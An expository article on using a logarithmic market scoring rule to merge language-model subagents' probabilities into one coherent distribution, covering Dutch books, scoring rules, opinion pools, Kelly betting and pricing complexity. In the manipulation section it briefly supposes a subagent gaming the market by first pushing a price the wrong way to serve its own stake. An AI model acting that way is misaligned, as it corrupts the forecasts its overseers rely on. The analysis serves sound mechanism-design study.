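# Prediction markets as a way to combine many AI agents' probabilities into one coherent distribution

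## The problem: agents that each see part of a question

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts whose payment depends on a future event. A contract might pay 1 dollar if a Democrat wins the next US presidential election and nothing otherwise. If it trades at 60 cents, observers usually read the price as the traders' collective estimate of a 60% chance. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (Chen, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) cites work in politics, business and disease surveillance in which these markets' forecasts were at least as accurate as the alternatives.

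A newer proposal moves the market inside a single AI system. The traders are instances of a language model, each working on part of one task, and the market is meant to combine their separate probabilities into one set that obeys the rules of probability. Some such method is needed when a developer splits a question between instances that cannot see each other's work.

### Why developers split tasks

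A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and long jobs fill it up. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, a guide to the company's coding tool, therefore recommends handing side jobs to subagents. In that tool, a subagent is an isolated instance of the model with its own context window. It may read dozens of files, but it returns only its result to the main conversation. More generally, a subagent is one of several model instances working on parts of a single task. *SwarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that manage such teams, describes a common arrangement in which an orchestrator plans the work and creates subagents with different roles, tools and local contexts. The subagents run in parallel and report back to the orchestrator.

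Splitting work among agents brings modest gains, at least in programming. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single agent with an agent that could delegate, on randomly drawn tasks that required building a whole program. Delegation raised the share of hidden tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. Part of the benefit on hard tasks seems to come from isolation itself. In long runs on three such tasks, single agents that periodically restarted with an empty conversation made faster early progress than agents that kept resuming an old one. Coding tests are weak evidence about forecasting, but if the pattern carries over, showing every subagent everything would lose some of the benefit of splitting the work.

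But isolation also limits what each agent knows. Anthropic's subagents report to the main conversation and cannot talk to one another. In some forecasting systems, agents don't even see the overall question. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses a prompt that has a model break a forecasting question into one to five subquestions for its colleagues, with the warning that the colleagues "don't know the top-level question".

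### Two sensible numbers that clash

*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a simple example of the problem. One component of a system assigns probability 0.6 to a Republican win, another assigns 0.6 to a Democratic win, and the system includes both numbers in its answer, even though they add up to 1.2.

Both credences (the probabilities agents assign to claims) can be reasonable. Suppose the race looks even before the subagents read anything, and the chance of a third winner is negligible. One subagent reads polls that favour the Republican at odds of 6 to 4, and the other reads turnout data that favour the Democrat at 6 to 4. Each updates correctly, so the first gives the Republican a probability of 0.6 and the second gives the Democrat 0.6. The problem arises when the orchestrator copies both answers into one list as if a single forecaster had produced them, even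 though they rest on different evidence.

We can see why this matters by treating the credences as prices. A security is a contract that pays 1 if a stated claim is true and 0 otherwise. Someone who buys both securities at the quoted prices pays 1.2, with the following results.

| Outcome | Republican security pays | Democratic security pays | Buyer's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican wins | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |
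| Democrat wins | 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| Someone else wins | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |

The buyer loses in every row, so the seller always profits. Economists call a set of trades with a guaranteed profit an arbitrage, and philosophers call it a Dutch book.

Kotawala also proves when such clashes can occur in systems that take each number from a single subagent. If no logical link connects one subagent's claims with another's, internally consistent answers always fit together. Any link that adds a real constraint makes a clash possible. Asking every subagent about every claim and averaging the answers would avoid the problem, but the amount of computation would then grow with the number of subagents, and avoiding that was a reason for splitting the work. Clashes are easy to produce in practice. Kotawala asked four specialists about one sector of a market each, without telling them that the sectors covered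 the whole field, and their probabilities summed to 2.50.

### Coherence and de Finetti's theorem

The outcome space is the set of all complete ways the world could turn out, exactly one of which is true. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single distribution over the outcome space could produce all of them. In the election example, the outcome space has three members, and the pair of securities pays (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0). Any distribution over the outcomes gives a weighted average of those three points, so the coherent pairs fill the triangle between them, where neither price is negative and the two sum to at most 1. The pair (0.6, 0.6) lies outside the triangle because it sums to 1.2. For any list of claims, the coherent set consists of all such weighted averages, and technical papers call it the marginal polytope. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence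 and proper scoring rules*, credit this description to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti.

By de Finetti's theorem, prices permit an arbitrage exactly when they are incoherent. The theorem assumes that whoever quotes the prices will buy or sell at them, and that the price of a package is the sum of the prices of its parts.

An example with two events, A and B, that cannot both happen shows why it holds. Let the prices of their securities be a and b, and let c be the price of a security on "A or B". One A security plus one B security always pays the same as one "A or B" security. If a + b is greater than c, a trader can sell the two separate securities, buy the combined one and keep a + b − c, because the later payments cancel. If c is greater, the trader can reverse every trade and keep c − a − b. These profits are zero only when c = a + b. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's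 *Dutch Book Arguments* gives this construction and similar ones for the other axioms of probability.

Conversely, if one distribution produces all the prices, the price of any package equals its average payment under that distribution. No package can pay more than its average in every outcome, so no arbitrage exists.

For longer lists of claims, *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* (2013) gives a geometric proof that also identifies trades guaranteed to lose money for whoever quoted the prices. The direction from the nearest coherent point to the quoted prices shows what to sell them. In the election case, the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5) and the difference is (0.1, 0.1), so the trade is to sell 0.1 of each security. The buyer pays 0.12 for the package at the quoted prices and never gets back more than 0.1.

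Incoherence can be much harder to spot than a sum of 1.2. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) gives a weather example in which P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) cannot exceed 1, because it is the probability of "warm or rainy". Suppose three subagents quote 0.8 for warm, 0.7 for rainy and 0.4 for both. The expression then equals 1.1, so the three probabilities are incoherent. Any two of them are compatible, though, so no two subagents could find the fault by comparing their probabilities.

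An incoherent agent is sure to lose money only if someone places the right bets against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the standard objections that the agent can decline to trade, or may never meet an opponent able to work out those bets. Inside an AI system, the money is often only a score. Incoherence matters mainly because later decisions would rest on contradictory probabilities, and because a subagent that knows nothing about the election could collect rewards intended for subagents that know about it.

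### Paying for honest credences

A market also has to give its traders a reason to reveal what they believe. The basic tool is a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters so that they maximise their expected payment by reporting their true credence. Two such rules recur in this literature. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who announces probability x receives ln x if the event happens and ln(1 − x) if it does not. Under the quadratic rule, the payments are −(1 − x)² and −x². These payments are never positive, but a designer can add a constant to them without changing anyone's incentives.

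For a forecaster whose true credence p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the proof that the logarithmic rule rewards honesty takes two lines:

- The expected reward is G(x) = p ln x + (1 − p) ln(1 − x), and its slope, p/x − (1 − p)/(1 − x), is zero only at x = p.
- The second derivative, −p/x² − (1 − p)/(1 − x)², is negative everywhere, so x = p is the unique maximum.

The wrong penalty formula can encourage forecasters to misreport their beliefs. Predd and colleagues consider a forecaster who believes a claim has probability 0.6 but could announce 0.65. Under the quadratic rule, exaggerating raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between forecast and result, exaggerating lowers the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47. Of the two proper rules, the quadratic rule never gives a penalty above 1 on a single claim, while the logarithmic penalty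 is infinite for a forecaster who gave zero probability to something that then happened.

Predd and colleagues prove that, under any proper scoring rule summed over a list of claims, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every possible outcome. The quotes of 0.6 and 0.6 incur a quadratic penalty of 0.52 if either main candidate wins and 0.72 if neither does. Changing them to 0.5 and 0.5 requires no new information about the election and lowers the penalty to 0.50 in all three cases.

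### Fifty hypotheses

The whole outcome space is easy to write down with two candidates, but each further yes-or-no hypothesis can double its size. Chen and colleagues describe a US presidential election as a list of winners in the 50 states, which gives 2^50, or about 10^15, possible outcomes with two parties. Storing one eight-byte number for each outcome would take about nine petabytes.

Prices for 50 claims are hard to keep coherent when some of the claims combine others. If the claims were logically unrelated, any list of prices would be coherent. Chen and colleagues mention securities on whether the same candidate will carry both Ohio and Florida, or whether the Republican will win at least one of Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia. In a combinatorial market, traders bet on such logical combinations and all prices must agree. A single trade on Ohio may then have to move the prices of many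 other securities, and keeping them all consistent is computationally intractable for many natural sets of bets. Subagents investigating a complicated question would produce claims of this kind, with shared causes and overlapping conditions.

### Coherence, accuracy and manipulation

Coherent credences can be less accurate than incoherent ones. Credences of 0.05 for the Republican and 0.95 for the Democrat are coherent, but if the Republican wins, their quadratic penalty is 1.805, more than three times that of the incoherent 0.6 and 0.6. Coherence depends only on how the credences relate to each other, which is why *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) can test forecasts for it without knowing how any event turned out. Accuracy can't be measured until the outcomes are known, because it depends on how closely the credences match them.

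Repairing a contradiction also does not fully combine the evidence behind it. If the turnout data in the earlier example instead favoured the Democrat at 9 to 1, the subagents would quote 0.6 for the Republican and 0.9 for the Democrat. Moving to the nearest coherent pair gives the Democrat 0.65. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the winner, multiplying the odds gives 6 to 1 for the Democrat, or about 0.86. The repaired answer is coherent but leaves out most of what the second subagent found. A market might do better if traders adjust to each other's information, but this would have to be tested.

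Resistance to manipulation is another separate goal. The two-line proof above covers one forecaster who reports once and cares only about the score. A subagent in a market may trade several times, watch others react to its trades, and have a stake in the decision that the final price informs. It could gain by first pushing a price the wrong way, and the resulting prices could still be coherent at every moment.

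### The internal market and the evidence for it

In an internal market, subagents would trade securities on the claims they are investigating, and the orchestrator would read the prices as the system's credences. Most designs use the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), the economist Robin Hanson's automated market maker, which always quotes prices derived from one distribution. Its arithmetic keeps the prices coherent whatever the traders know, so coherence is no evidence that they know anything. The designer also has to specify which claims exclude or imply which others. Kotawala's repair method needs these links too, and Kotawala notes that recovering them from free-form model transcripts remains an open problem.

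There are other ways to combine agents' forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), for instance, runs several agents that search and forecast independently, then has a supervisor agent examine their reasoning, look for disagreements and search further to resolve them. A market therefore has to beat methods like this as well as the raw, contradictory list of probabilities.

Theorems can establish what a market maker guarantees and how much computation exact prices require, but their conclusions about traders hold only for traders who behave as the theorems assume. Researchers have also replayed recorded bets through approximate market makers to test speed and forecasting accuracy on realistic data, but the recorded traders never saw the new prices and could not respond to them. In markets with human participants, traders do respond to prices and sometimes deliberately try to manipulate them, but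 people are likely to have more varied knowledge than copies of one model. Trading cannot cancel a mistake that every trader shares, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that in markets of ten language-model agents, the agents were all right or all wrong together far more often than independent errors would produce.

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that give each model different information about the same question. In one task from *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), three traders use an LMSR market over six rounds to price a claim about a company's profits. The claim is true if at least two of three underlying conditions hold. The experimenters know what the traders' pooled information implies, so they can check whether the price matches it. This task is still far smaller than a problem with 2^50 outcomes.

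## How the logarithmic market scoring rule works and what its price means

An ordinary exchange would work badly for three or ten subagents, because every buyer has to find a seller. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes the extreme case, in which only one person is informed about an event and everyone else knows that they are not. Nobody has a reason to bet against the informed person, so the price never reflects what that person knows. An automated market maker avoids this problem because it is a program that always offers to buy and sell at its quoted prices. Its sponsor expects it to lose some money, which traders can earn by improving the forecast, so even a single informed subagent has a reason to trade.

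Hanson built the LMSR from the logarithmic scoring rule. The market always displays a probability distribution, and anyone may replace it with another. Whoever does so will receive the score of the new distribution and pay the score of the old one. With all scores multiplied by a positive number b, a trader who moves the probability of the outcome that eventually happens from p to p′ earns

b ln p′ − b ln p = b ln(p′/p).

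The trader cannot change the old score, so maximising the expected profit of this one trade means maximising the expected score of the new distribution. Under a proper scoring rule, the best choice is the trader's true credence. Traders who plan several trades ahead can have other incentives.

### Shares, costs and prices

Most software presents the LMSR as a shop that sells securities. Suppose there are N outcomes, exactly one of which will happen, and traders hold qᵢ shares of the security on outcome i. The market maker keeps track of a cost function:

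C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(q_N/b)).

A trader who changes the holdings from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase of security i is the slope of C in that direction:

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(q_N/b)).

Whatever the traders do, these prices are positive and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, extend the formula to securities on logical combinations of events. The price of "A or B" is the sum of the prices of all outcomes in which A or B is true. All these prices come from one distribution, so the LMSR never offers an arbitrage.

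The shop and the scoring rule pay traders the same amounts. Taking logarithms of the price formula gives b ln pᵢ = qᵢ − C(q). If outcome i happens, a trader who moved the holdings from q to q′ collects q′ᵢ − qᵢ, having already paid C(q′) − C(q). The trader's profit is therefore b ln p′ᵢ − b ln pᵢ, the same as under the scoring rule. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2007) instead derives the cost function from the logarithmic score.

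Suppose a market on a single yes-or-no event has b = 100 and a starting price of 0.5. A subagent with credence 0.8 wants to raise the price to 0.8, where the odds are 4 to 1. It must buy 100 ln 4 = 138.6 shares, which cost 100 ln 2.5 = 91.6, or about 0.66 each. If the event happens, the shares pay 138.6 and the subagent gains 47.0; otherwise it loses the 91.6. Its expected profit by its own credence is 19.3. A second subagent with credence 0.6 then moves the price back down.

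| Trader | Price change | Profit if the event happens | Profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| First subagent | 0.5 to 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
| Second subagent | 0.8 to 0.6 | −28.8 | +69.3 |
| Both together | 0.5 to 0.6 | +18.2 | −22.3 |

The bottom row equals what one trader would have earned by moving the price straight from 0.5 to 0.6. Each new trader pays off the previous one, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first price and the last.

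### What the sponsor can lose

This cancellation also limits the sponsor's loss. If outcome i happens, the traders' combined profit is b ln(final price/initial price). The final price cannot exceed 1, and if all N outcomes started at the same price, the initial price was 1/N. The sponsor therefore loses at most b ln N, regardless of the number of traders or trades. In the binary example the limit is 100 ln 2 = 69.3. The sponsor comes close to losing that much only if the final price of the true outcome is close to 1, which means the market's forecast was excellent. If trading lowers the price of the true outcome, the sponsor makes a profit.

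The market maker's maximum loss grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, so even very large outcome spaces are cheap to subsidise. A market over every combination of n yes-or-no events has 2ⁿ outcomes and a maximum loss of b ln(2ⁿ) = n × b ln 2, the same as n separate binary markets with the same b. For the 50 states in a US presidential election, the market maker could lose at most 3,466 under either arrangement with b = 100, but the joint market also accepts bets on any combination of states. The joint market is also just as deep, because buying s shares of any security with price p costs b ln(1 − p + p e^(s/b)) in both.

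Hanson makes a more general comparison using entropy, the average of −ln p, which measures the uncertainty in a distribution. If the sponsor starts the market at its own beliefs and the traders eventually discover the truth, the sponsor's expected loss is b times the entropy of those beliefs. The entropy of a joint distribution is never more than the sum of the separate events' entropies, so a joint market's expected loss is never more than that of separate markets with the same b. Suppose the sponsor gives each of two states an even chance of going Republican and a 90% chance that both go the same way. With b = 100, the expected loss is 101.8 for the joint market and 138.6 in total for two separate ones.

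In the worst case, though, the sponsor can lose more with the joint market. In the same example, the joint market starts with a price of only 0.05 on each of the two split results. If one of these happens and the traders foresee it, the joint market loses 299.6, more than twice the most that the separate markets could lose. These figures also leave out the computation needed to set the prices, which can be prohibitive.

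### Betting on one link at a time

Subagents with narrow assignments must be able to correct one part of the distribution without changing parts they know nothing about. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, Hanson (2007) proves that the LMSR allows this for conditional bets, a property he calls modularity.

Suppose a market covers rain on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. It puts the chance of rain on Monday at 40% and, if Monday is wet, the chance of rain on Tuesday at 50%. A subagent that has studied how long storms last thinks the 50% should be 80%. To raise the market's estimate to 80%, it buys shares that pay if both Monday and Tuesday are wet and sells shares that pay if Monday is wet and Tuesday is dry. With b = 100, it will gain 47.0 if both days are wet and lose 91.6 if Monday is wet and Tuesday is dry. If Monday is dry, it neither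 gains nor loses.

The profit formula shows why the bet doesn't change Monday's price. On every outcome with a dry Monday, the subagent's profit is b ln(new price/old price), which must be zero. Those prices therefore stay the same, and so does their sum, the probability of a dry Monday. Among the outcomes where both days are wet, the LMSR multiplies every price by the same factor, so the chance of rain on Wednesday given two wet days doesn't change either. If Wednesday's weather depended on Monday's only through Tuesday's before the bet, that remains true afterward.

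Other prices can still move. If Tuesday had a 30% chance of rain after a dry Monday, its overall chance rises from 38% to 50%. Wednesday's chance also rises if Tuesday's weather affects it. These changes follow from the subagent's correction.

Hanson also proves that, with three or more outcomes, no other market scoring rule has this property. Under the quadratic rule, for example, the price of each outcome depends on the total number of shares sold, so a conditional bet that buys more shares than it sells changes prices on outcomes where the trader has nothing at stake. In a system of specialised subagents, one specialist's trade could then shift another's estimates without any evidence to justify the change.

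### The last trader sets the price

The LMSR guarantees one coherent distribution, but it does much less to combine what the traders know. A subagent that cares only about expected profit, has enough money and looks only at the present trade will move the price to its own credence. Suppose three such subagents hold credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 and trade once each. The final price is 0.2 if they trade in that order and 0.6 if they trade in the reverse order. Chakraborty and Das (2015), in *Market Scoring Rules Act As Opinion Pools For Risk-Averse Agents*, note that the mechanism plays no active part in combining the information from earlier trades.

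A trader can combine its own evidence with that of earlier traders by learning from the current price. Suppose two subagents start from an even chance and each finds independent evidence that favours the event 4 to 1. The first moves the price to 0.8. The second infers the strength of the first's evidence from that price, multiplies it by the strength of its own to get odds of 16 to 1, and correctly raises the price to 0.94. To do this, the second subagent has to know that the first price reflected separate evidence. If both had read the same article, the correct price would have been 0.8.

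If the subagents ignore the price when they form their credences, earlier traders can keep their influence only if there are limits on how far each subagent trades. We can describe the result in terms of opinion pools, which are formulas that combine several agents' probabilities into one. Two are standard, and Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) use both in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* to study how parts of a neural network might combine. Both pools give each agent a weight, and the weights sum to 1.

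- A linear pool takes the weighted average of the agents' probabilities for each outcome.
- A logarithmic pool raises each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiplies the results together and rescales them so that the outcomes' probabilities sum to 1.

For a single yes-or-no event, logarithmic pooling averages log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)). With equal weights, credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 combine to 0.50 under linear pooling and 0.49 under logarithmic pooling.

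A linear pool can average probabilities one claim at a time and still produce a coherent result, provided that each agent's probabilities are coherent and the weights are the same for every claim. A logarithmic pool has to combine whole distributions. Suppose one agent gives three exclusive outcomes probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, while another gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Averaging the log-odds of each claim separately produces 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, which sum to only 0.9. Pooling the whole distributions produces about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.15, which sum to 1 apart from rounding.

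No pool has every desirable property. Hanson's 2003 paper lists three from the earlier literature: events that every agent considers independent stay independent, new information has the same effect whether it arrives before or after pooling, and dropping a variable has the same effect before or after pooling. A pool with any two of these properties must copy a single agent, known as a dictator. The linear pool, for instance, does not preserve independence. If one agent gives two independent events a 90% chance each and another gives them 10% each, the average puts each event at 50% but both together at 41%, when independence would require 25%. In an LMSR with unconstrained, stubborn traders, the last trader is the dictator.

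### Budgets and risk aversion

A limited budget keeps a subagent from setting the price on its own. With b = 100 and a price of 0.5, a subagent that can lose at most 20 can raise the price only to 0.59. But a budget alone does not produce a proper average. A subagent that cares only about expected profit would spend the full 20 whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.99, so the price would reflect the direction of its bet and the size of its budget, but very little of its confidence.

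Risk aversion makes the size of a trade depend on confidence. Chakraborty and Das prove that when a risk-averse trader trades under any well-behaved market scoring rule, the new price falls strictly between the old price and the trader's credence, if the two differ. After a series of such trades, the price is some opinion pool of the starting price and all the traders' credences.

For the LMSR, they identify the kind of trader that produces each standard pool. Suppose a trader assigns a profit of c the utility τ(1 − e^(−c/τ)), where a larger τ means more tolerance for risk. At the trader's best stopping point, the odds in the market equal the trader's own odds multiplied by the ratio of the value of an extra dollar if the event happens to its value if it does not. For this utility function, the logarithm of that ratio is −1/τ times the difference between the two profits, and in an LMSR that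 difference is b times the change in log-odds. Writing ℓ for log-odds, this gives

ℓ(new price) = ℓ(credence) − (b/τ)[ℓ(new price) − ℓ(old price)],

and therefore

ℓ(new price) = [τ ℓ(credence) + b ℓ(old price)] / (τ + b).

The new price is a logarithmic pool of the old price and the trader's credence, in which the trader's weight is τ/(τ + b). With τ = b = 100, a trader with credence 0.8 raises the price from 0.5 to 0.67.

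The linear pool requires a more unusual utility function, ln(e^((c+B)/b) − 1), where B is the trader's budget. The trader's weight is then 1 − e^(−B/b). With a budget of 20 and b = 100, the weight is 0.18, and a subagent with credence 0.8 moves the price from 0.5 to 0.55. The utility function contains b, so the trader's attitude to risk has to depend on the market maker's choice of b. Human traders would be unlikely to have such a utility function, but the designer of an internal market could give it to the subagents.

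These averages still give later traders more weight. If every trader has τ = b and trades once, the last one has a weight of 1/2, the one before 1/4, and so on. The credences 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 now produce a final price of 0.39 in that order and 0.56 in reverse. Chakraborty and Das consider extra weight for late traders reasonable if information improves with time, but the order in which subagents finish reading their files may have nothing to do with quality. A lower τ makes the weights more even. At τ = 10 and b = 100, the three traders' weights are all between 0.07 and 0.10, but the starting price has a weight of 0.75, and outweighing it takes many more trades.

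Chakraborty and Das also argue that if the credences of a long series of traders are drawn independently from the same source, the market's log-odds converge with high probability to the average of that source. This can be only approximately true when τ is fixed and equal for all traders, because each new trader still moves the market's log-odds the same fraction w of the way to their own. The variance of the market's log-odds therefore settles at w/(2 − w) of a single trader's variance, which is a third for τ = b and about a twentieth for τ = b/10.

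### Kelly betting and track records

Unlike the weights so far, a trader's weight under Kelly betting depends on whether it has been right before. A Kelly bettor stakes the fraction of its wealth that maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth after the bet. For a trader with credence π that buys at price p, this fraction is (π − p)/(1 − p). A subagent with a wealth of 100 and credence 0.8 would spend 60 at a price of 0.5, ending with 160 if it was right and 40 if it was wrong.

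*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) studies a market where all the traders are Kelly bettors. Instead of a market maker, it has an auctioneer who finds the price at which buyers and sellers want the same number of shares, and the traders treat that price as given. At price p, a trader with wealth w and credence π wants w(π − p)/(p(1 − p)) shares, where a negative number means betting against the event. When these quantities sum to zero, p equals the average of the traders' credences weighted by wealth, so the market price is a linear pool.

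When the result comes in, wealth moves to the traders who gave it a higher probability. If a trader's probability is π and the market price is p, the trader's wealth is multiplied by π/p if the event happens and by (1 − π)/(1 − p) if it does not. This is Bayes' rule, with each trader's share of the total wealth treated as the probability that this trader is the one to believe. If three subagents with equal wealth and credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 bet at the resulting price of 0.5 and the event happens, their shares become 0.40, 0.47 and 0.13, so the third subagent will have much less influence on the next question.

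The traders' wealth also yields a guarantee for the market's accuracy over many questions. Let the market's loss on a question be −ln of the probability that it gave to the actual result, and define each trader's loss in the same way. Let L be the market's total loss and Lᵢ the total for trader i, who started with a share wᵢ of the wealth. That trader's share at the end is wᵢe^(L − Lᵢ). A share cannot exceed 1, so

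L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

With ten subagents of equal initial wealth, the market's total loss exceeds the best subagent's by at most 2.3. Over 1,000 questions, that averages at most 0.0023 per question. The bound holds however the questions turn out, even if an adversary chooses the results.

Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed credences who bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of 0.5. Over 150 rounds, the price closely tracked how often the event had happened so far, purely because money moved between traders. They also simulated more cautious traders, who stake a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. This is equivalent to betting the full Kelly amount after moving one's credence part of the way towards the market price. When traders staked a fifth of the full amount, the price stayed more volatile and reflected recent results more than old ones. Still, deferring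 to the crowd is often sensible. In one sports forecasting contest they cite, a simple average of all entries beat 99.7% of participants.

Small Kelly bettors have nearly the same effect in an LMSR. Each share raises the LMSR price by about p(1 − p)/b, so a Kelly bettor's order moves the price by about w(π − p)/b. The new price is therefore approximately a linear pool of the old price and the trader's belief, with weight w/b on the belief. Chakraborty and Das found the same approximate result, analytically and in simulation, for budgets that are small compared with b.

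For an AI system, this is probably the best argument that a market can improve on a simple average, because subagents with good records would gain influence automatically. But the benefit depends on carrying wealth from one question to the next and on learning the results, and in many tasks neither is possible. The guarantee is also relative to the best single member, while the work was split up so that the system would know more than any one member. In the earlier example of two subagents with independent evidence of 4 to 1, a wealth-weighted average of their credences is still 0.8, not 0.94. Every opinion pool also gives 0.8, since a pool must return the members' shared probability when they all agree.

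A market is also less useful once a designer has programmed the stakes. If the orchestrator can see every subagent's credence and wealth, it can calculate the weighted average directly and update the weights by Bayes' rule without any trading. A market is worth the added complexity only if traders respond intelligently to prices or bet on many linked claims that no single subagent could cover.

### The same formula in online learning

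The LMSR's price formula also appears in the machine learning problem of learning from expert advice. In each round, an algorithm divides a total weight of 1 among N experts, and then each expert incurs a loss between 0 and 1. The algorithm's loss is the weighted average of the experts' losses. Its regret after T rounds is its total loss minus that of the best single expert. The Weighted Majority method gives each expert an exponential weight, proportional to e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and η is a learning rate.

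Chen and Vaughan (2010) prove in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* that an LMSR can calculate exactly these weights. Each outcome represents an expert. A simulated trader sells ε shares of outcome i for each unit of loss expert i incurs, so the holdings after any round are qᵢ = −εLᵢ. Substituting this into the price formula gives prices proportional to e^(−εLᵢ/b), which are the Weighted Majority weights with η = ε/b.

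The limit on the sponsor's loss then becomes a limit on regret. Chen and Vaughan show that regret is at most

(b ln N)/ε + εT/b.

The first term comes from the market maker's maximum loss, and the second accounts for price movement during each trade. Setting ε = b√(ln N/T) makes the two terms equal, for a total of 2√(T ln N), so average regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. Average regret depends on N only through its logarithm, so a problem with 2^50 outcomes needs only 50 times as many rounds as one with two outcomes to reach the same average.

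The theorem shows that the LMSR is an efficient way to learn from a sequence of trades, but not that the trades are informative. In the Kelly market, the experts were traders, and the bound compared their forecasts with real events. Here the experts are outcomes, and the losses come from trades. If every subagent keeps buying the wrong outcome, the prices will move towards it, and the theorem will still hold.

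Chen and Vaughan show that LMSR prices are the distribution p that maximises the sum of all pᵢqᵢ plus b times the entropy of p. The sum is larger when p puts more probability on the outcomes traders have bought most, and the entropy is largest when p is uniform. A large b therefore keeps prices close to uniform until traders have bought many shares.

### Choosing b

The parameter b sets both the depth of the market and the size of the subsidy. With b = 100 and a price of 0.5, about four shares move the price by 0.01. With b = 1,000 it takes about 40, and the maximum loss rises from 69.3 to 693. Chen and Pennock show that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. For a given maximum loss, no market maker in the broad class they study can be deeper than another at every price. Any binary market maker whose depth never falls below the LMSR's minimum depth at b = 100 must risk losing at least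 50, so the LMSR's 69.3 is not far above the minimum.

The effect on accuracy is harder to see. Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues (2017), in *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets*, divide the gap between the true probabilities and the current prices into three parts:

- Sampling error is the gap between the truth and the prices that the traders would reach by trading only with each other. It exists because their credences are noisy.
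- Market-maker bias is the further gap between those prices and the ones at which trading with the market maker would finally stop.
- Convergence error is whatever distance remains because trading has not yet finished.

Dudík and colleagues model traders who have the exponential utility function described above and may trade repeatedly. If the noise in the traders' credences is independent, sampling error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of traders. Dudík and colleagues don't address correlated credences, which matter a great deal when the traders are copies of one model. If the errors of any two subagents have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error cannot fall below ρ times the variance of one subagent's error, regardless of how many subagents trade or what value of b is chosen.

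The market-maker bias is roughly proportional to b when b is small. In a binary market, the final log-odds are a weighted average of the starting log-odds, weighted by b, and each trader's log-odds, weighted by that trader's τ. Suppose ten subagents with τ = 10 all have a credence of 0.8 and the market starts at 0.5. Trading will stop at a price of 0.798 if b = 1, 0.78 if b = 10 and 0.67 if b = 100, which is well below the credence that all ten subagents share.

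But if b is very small, traders need many rounds to reach positions they are all content to keep, because each trade moves the price most of the way to the trader's credence while only a few shares change hands. Dudík and colleagues prove that each trade multiplies the convergence error by a roughly constant factor, which approaches 1 as b approaches zero, so the error barely shrinks. In simulations with ten traders and five securities, larger values of b gave lower total error when the market ran only briefly, while smaller values did better after more trades.

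They advise setting b in proportion to the total amount of money that traders are willing to risk. Organisers of public markets have to guess that amount, but the designer of an internal market can set the budgets, the number of rounds and b together. However, language models are not guaranteed to trade like the risk-averse agents in the model.

Dudík and colleagues also tested whether coherent pricing makes forecasts more accurate. They compared an LMSR over K exclusive outcomes with K independent binary markets, whose prices need not sum to 1. With b set so that both designs had the same bias, and with equally risk-averse traders, neither needed more than about twice as many trades as the other to reach the same accuracy. The LMSR's clear advantage was its smaller maximum loss. For 100 outcomes and b = 100, its maximum loss was 461, while that of the independent markets was at least 3,466.

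This result suggests that coherence does not improve forecasts by itself, but it depends on the assumption that each trader already has coherent beliefs about every outcome. Dudík and colleagues cite experimental evidence that the LMSR may have a larger advantage when traders' beliefs are incoherent or when each trader knows about only some of the events, as subagents with separate assignments would.

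## Why exact prices are too hard to compute

The LMSR's price formula has one term for every outcome. A computer that handled a billion terms a second would need about 13 days to price one security on 50 yes-or-no events, and about 40 trillion years for 100 events. Faster exact pricing would need a shortcut that avoids going through every outcome, just as a formula gives the sum of the numbers from 1 to a million without adding each one. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen et al.) proves that for several very simple kinds of bet, any such shortcut that always worked would also give a fast way to solve a large class of counting problems for which no fast method is known.

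### A price is a ratio of counts

If an LMSR starts with the same price on every outcome, the opening price of a claim is the share of outcomes in which the claim is true. With two events, A and B, the claim "A or B" is true in three of the four outcomes, so it opens at 0.75.

Trading turns this into a weighted count. Every outcome starts with a weight of 1, and buying s shares of a security multiplies by e^(s/b) the weight of each outcome in which the security pays. The price of a claim is the total weight of the outcomes in which it is true, divided by the total weight of all outcomes.

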